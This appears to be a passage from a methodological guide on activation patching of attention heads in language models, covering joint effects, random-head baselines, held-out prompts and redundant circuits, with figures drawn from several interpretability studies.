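A sweep scores each head alone, and these scores don't necessarily add up. For a set of heads $H$, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is

$$I(H) = E(H) - \sum_{h \in H} E(h)$$

A negative value means that the heads' contributions overlap, and a positive value means that they work better together. Dura and colleagues saw an extreme case, in which patching single heads produced no meaningful shift but patching about a dozen together did.

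*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* applied joint patching to groups of heads. The models had to complete patterns of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). With ten examples, they nearly always got this right. With none, they had no way of knowing the rule. The study took head outputs from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with none. It tested two groups: symbolic induction heads, which predict which position in the pattern comes next, and retrieval heads, which supply the actual word. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule:

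| Heads patched | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Symbolic induction | 31.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Retrieval | 17.5% | 48.0% | 15.5% |
| Both groups | 56.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| The same number of random heads | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

In Qwen, patching the groups separately gains a total of 22 points, but patching them together gains 44. In Llama, the separate gains total 78.5 points and the joint gain is 69.5, so the groups' contributions partly overlap. Because accuracy has a threshold, it may exaggerate the synergy in Qwen.

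A patch can produce high accuracy by carrying either the rule or just the answer, so the study repeated the test with "shuffled-token" prompts, which followed the same rule but used entirely different words. With these as the source, patching Llama's symbolic induction heads gave an accuracy of 38.5%, about the same as before, so the information these heads carry hardly depends on the words. In Gemma, accuracy fell from 31.0% to 23.0%, which suggests that its heads also carry some word-specific information. The ABA effect in Qwen was too small for a useful comparison, but on the ABB rule, about half of the gain remained when the words were different.

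Another approach is to select the heads jointly from the start. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long sequences of repeated symbols. They measured how the logit difference between two unrelated words changed when one symbol appeared 150 times instead of 50. If $\Delta$ is this change, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ the change that remains after zeroing a set of heads, and $\Gamma$ the shift produced by patching those heads from one count to the other, their two scores are

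$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|} \qquad\qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

The removal and recovery scores each have a maximum of 1 and penalise overshooting, so a set can't improve its score by leaving out heads that work in the opposite direction. The search added one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already selected. The comparison sets had the same number of heads, chosen by their individual patching scores. The jointly selected sets had a higher sum of removal and recovery for all four ways of ordering the symbols, by 0.02 to 0.17 out of a possible 2.

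### Comparing them with random heads

Patching any group of heads can change the output, so the unpatched model alone is a poor baseline. In the symbolic-circuit study, patching random heads into prompts that already contained one example changed accuracy by up to 10 points, raising it in some models and lowering it in another.

Comparing the selected heads with one random set isn't enough. Kadir and Sonntag tested their sets of 100 heads by forcing them to attend to either the part of an image with the right answer or a part with a wrong one. The score was the resulting difference in the right answer's probability. Single random sets, matched to the selected heads by layer, scored from −0.34 to 0.84, while the best selected set scored 0.17. A researcher with one random set could therefore have concluded that the selected heads were far better or far worse than chance, depending on which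 set they drew. None of the 12 selected sets stood out when each was compared with 20 random sets.

With $B$ random sets, of which $k$ score at least as high as the selected one, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random set of heads, 0.048 with 20, and 0.001 with 1,000. The best random score is also worth reporting. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of cues that sway a model's answers, the best of 30 random sets reached a recovery score of 0.29 in Gemma-2-2B.

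Random heads used for comparison should come from the same layers as the selected heads, because typical effects can vary with depth. Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right answer on the copying task. Four of them were in the first two layers. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads from any layer and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected heads. Huang removed the heads one at a time, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing all five together.

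If removing the selected heads does more damage than removing random heads, the selected heads matter, but they may not be specific to the task. Huang also measured the damage to arithmetic and subtracted it from the damage to copying. Removing the same heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer in arithmetic by about 0.27, which left a difference of 0.14. About 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. In a repeat with more examples, the difference fell to 0.06, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The heads clearly affect copying, but they may also affect many other tasks in GPT-2 small.

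### Testing on new prompts

Choosing heads and measuring their effect on the same prompts exaggerates the effect, because the selection favours heads that happened to score well on those prompts. Choosing the number of heads on the same prompts adds a second bias. Gandikota and colleagues avoided both with three separate sets of prompt pairs:

1. **Discovery (200 pairs).** They patched all 1,152 heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect on a logit difference.
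2. **Validation (100 pairs).** They patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together. A rule fixed in advance selected the smallest number that produced the predicted answer in at least 80% of cases.
3. **Test (500 pairs).** They ran the chosen set on pairs that had played no part in either choice.

The rule selected 16 heads that determine which panel holds the answer. Patching their outputs produced the predicted letter in 85.9% of the test cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Scores for two other kinds of patch fell from 83.5% in validation to 81.0% in the test, and from 85.0% to 83.1%. These drops are small, and some drop is expected when a researcher stops at the first number of heads that passes a threshold.

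New prompts made by the same method can share features that the heads depend on. Gandikota and colleagues therefore reused the 16 heads, without searching again, on questions that identified the panel in other ways. Patching them produced the predicted answer in 96.9% of cases when the question named a colour and 93.8% when it named both a colour and a shape. The rate was 75.4% when the panels contained short words instead of letters.

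Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only sequences of symbols, then tested them on a different kind of task, in which the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two claims had more support. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

A separate test set can still repeat the prompts used for selection. In the same study, this happened for three of the four symbol orderings, because each count allowed only one possible prompt. Only the random ordering tested the heads on new sequences. Jointly selected heads had their largest advantage over individually ranked ones there, so reusing prompts doesn't explain that advantage.

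### Representing, restoring and removing

A researcher can test three separate things about a head: whether its output represents a pattern, whether restoring that output makes the right answer more likely, and whether the model needs the head. The pattern-completion study *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* tested all three and found that the patching effect best identified the heads that accuracy depended on. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching effect, out of 5,120, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

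The paper also examined "repetition heads", which attend to repeated symbols and tended to represent the pattern more clearly. Removing 130 of them lowered accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, and a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later heads. Other heads attend mainly to a symbol that appears only once, as people's eyes tend to do. Removing 800 of these left accuracy at 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically reduced it below 50%.

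The patching ranking had an advantage in this comparison because both the patching score and the removal test measure the model's answers. The study also used only five random sets for each comparison, and these matched the selected heads in number but not in layer. The paper acknowledges that layer-matched sets would help show whether the specific heads matter or only their position in the model.

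Restoring and removing the same heads can give opposite results. Gandikota and colleagues found 32 heads that read the letter from the chosen panel. Patching their queries redirected the answer to another panel in 74.0% of cases. But when they blocked these heads' access to the image, the model still answered 88.2% of cases correctly, because information about the letter had also reached other tokens. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% of answers correct. Patching therefore correctly identified what the heads do, but it didn't show that the model depends on them.

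### When different heads do the same job

If two metrics select different heads, both may be right. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the IOI task, then searched for another while penalising any connection that the first had used. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit preferred the right name on every test prompt.

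When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit's connections, accuracy fell to 46.2%, close to guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. A removal test can therefore make a circuit look indispensable when a largely different circuit can do the task alone.

This result has limits. The search deliberately looked for different circuits, so circuits found by ordinary searches should overlap more. The circuits also consist of connections, so two circuits can differ while using the same heads. Accuracy only measures which name scores higher, so the two circuits could differ considerably in confidence.

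In the study of 75 copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found different connections that served the same function. To check that their method could recognise a real difference, they also trained small models to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. The method detected the difference in six models where direct tests had shown that the two rules relied on different components.

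A researcher can compare the lists from two metrics by patching three groups separately on new prompts: the heads on both lists, those only on the first and those only on the second. If the heads unique to one list have no more effect than random heads, they are probably false positives. If both unique groups have clear effects, each metric has missed heads that matter. If both have clear effects but adding one group to the other list changes the total effect little, the two groups probably provide much of the same information.

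### Does the metric matter less in confirmation?

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the choice of metric matters most in exploratory patching, when a researcher is looking for heads. In confirmatory patching, the question is closer to yes or no, so they expect all the metrics to agree.

Gandikota and colleagues provide good support for their choice of heads. They ranked heads by a logit difference but tested them by whether the patched model gave the predicted answer. It did so in 85.9% of cases with the selected heads and 0.1% with random ones, a gap so large that another reasonable metric would be unlikely to reverse it. They also checked a separate, previously known set of heads and found that the patch moved those heads' attention to the predicted panel in 81.2% of cases.

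In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right even before any heads were removed, so its accuracy couldn't fall further. A researcher who used accuracy to test whether the five heads were specific to copying would have seen no damage to arithmetic, and any loss in copying would have looked specific. Log-probability showed that removing the heads also harmed arithmetic. Accuracy on the copying task started at 99.5%, so it could have missed a loss of confidence that didn't change the answers.

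The choice of metric therefore matters less for confirming heads than for selecting them, but only if the effect is large and the metric can change measurably on both the task and the controls. The choice still matters for claims about specificity or about how much of the behaviour the heads explain.

Other choices in a confirmatory test can matter even more. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits, they kept either only the selected connections or every outgoing connection from the components involved. The second, more lenient version raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Patching a head's whole output is similarly lenient, because it changes what every later component receives from that head. If such a patch succeeds, it can confirm that a set of heads matters, but not how those heads are connected.
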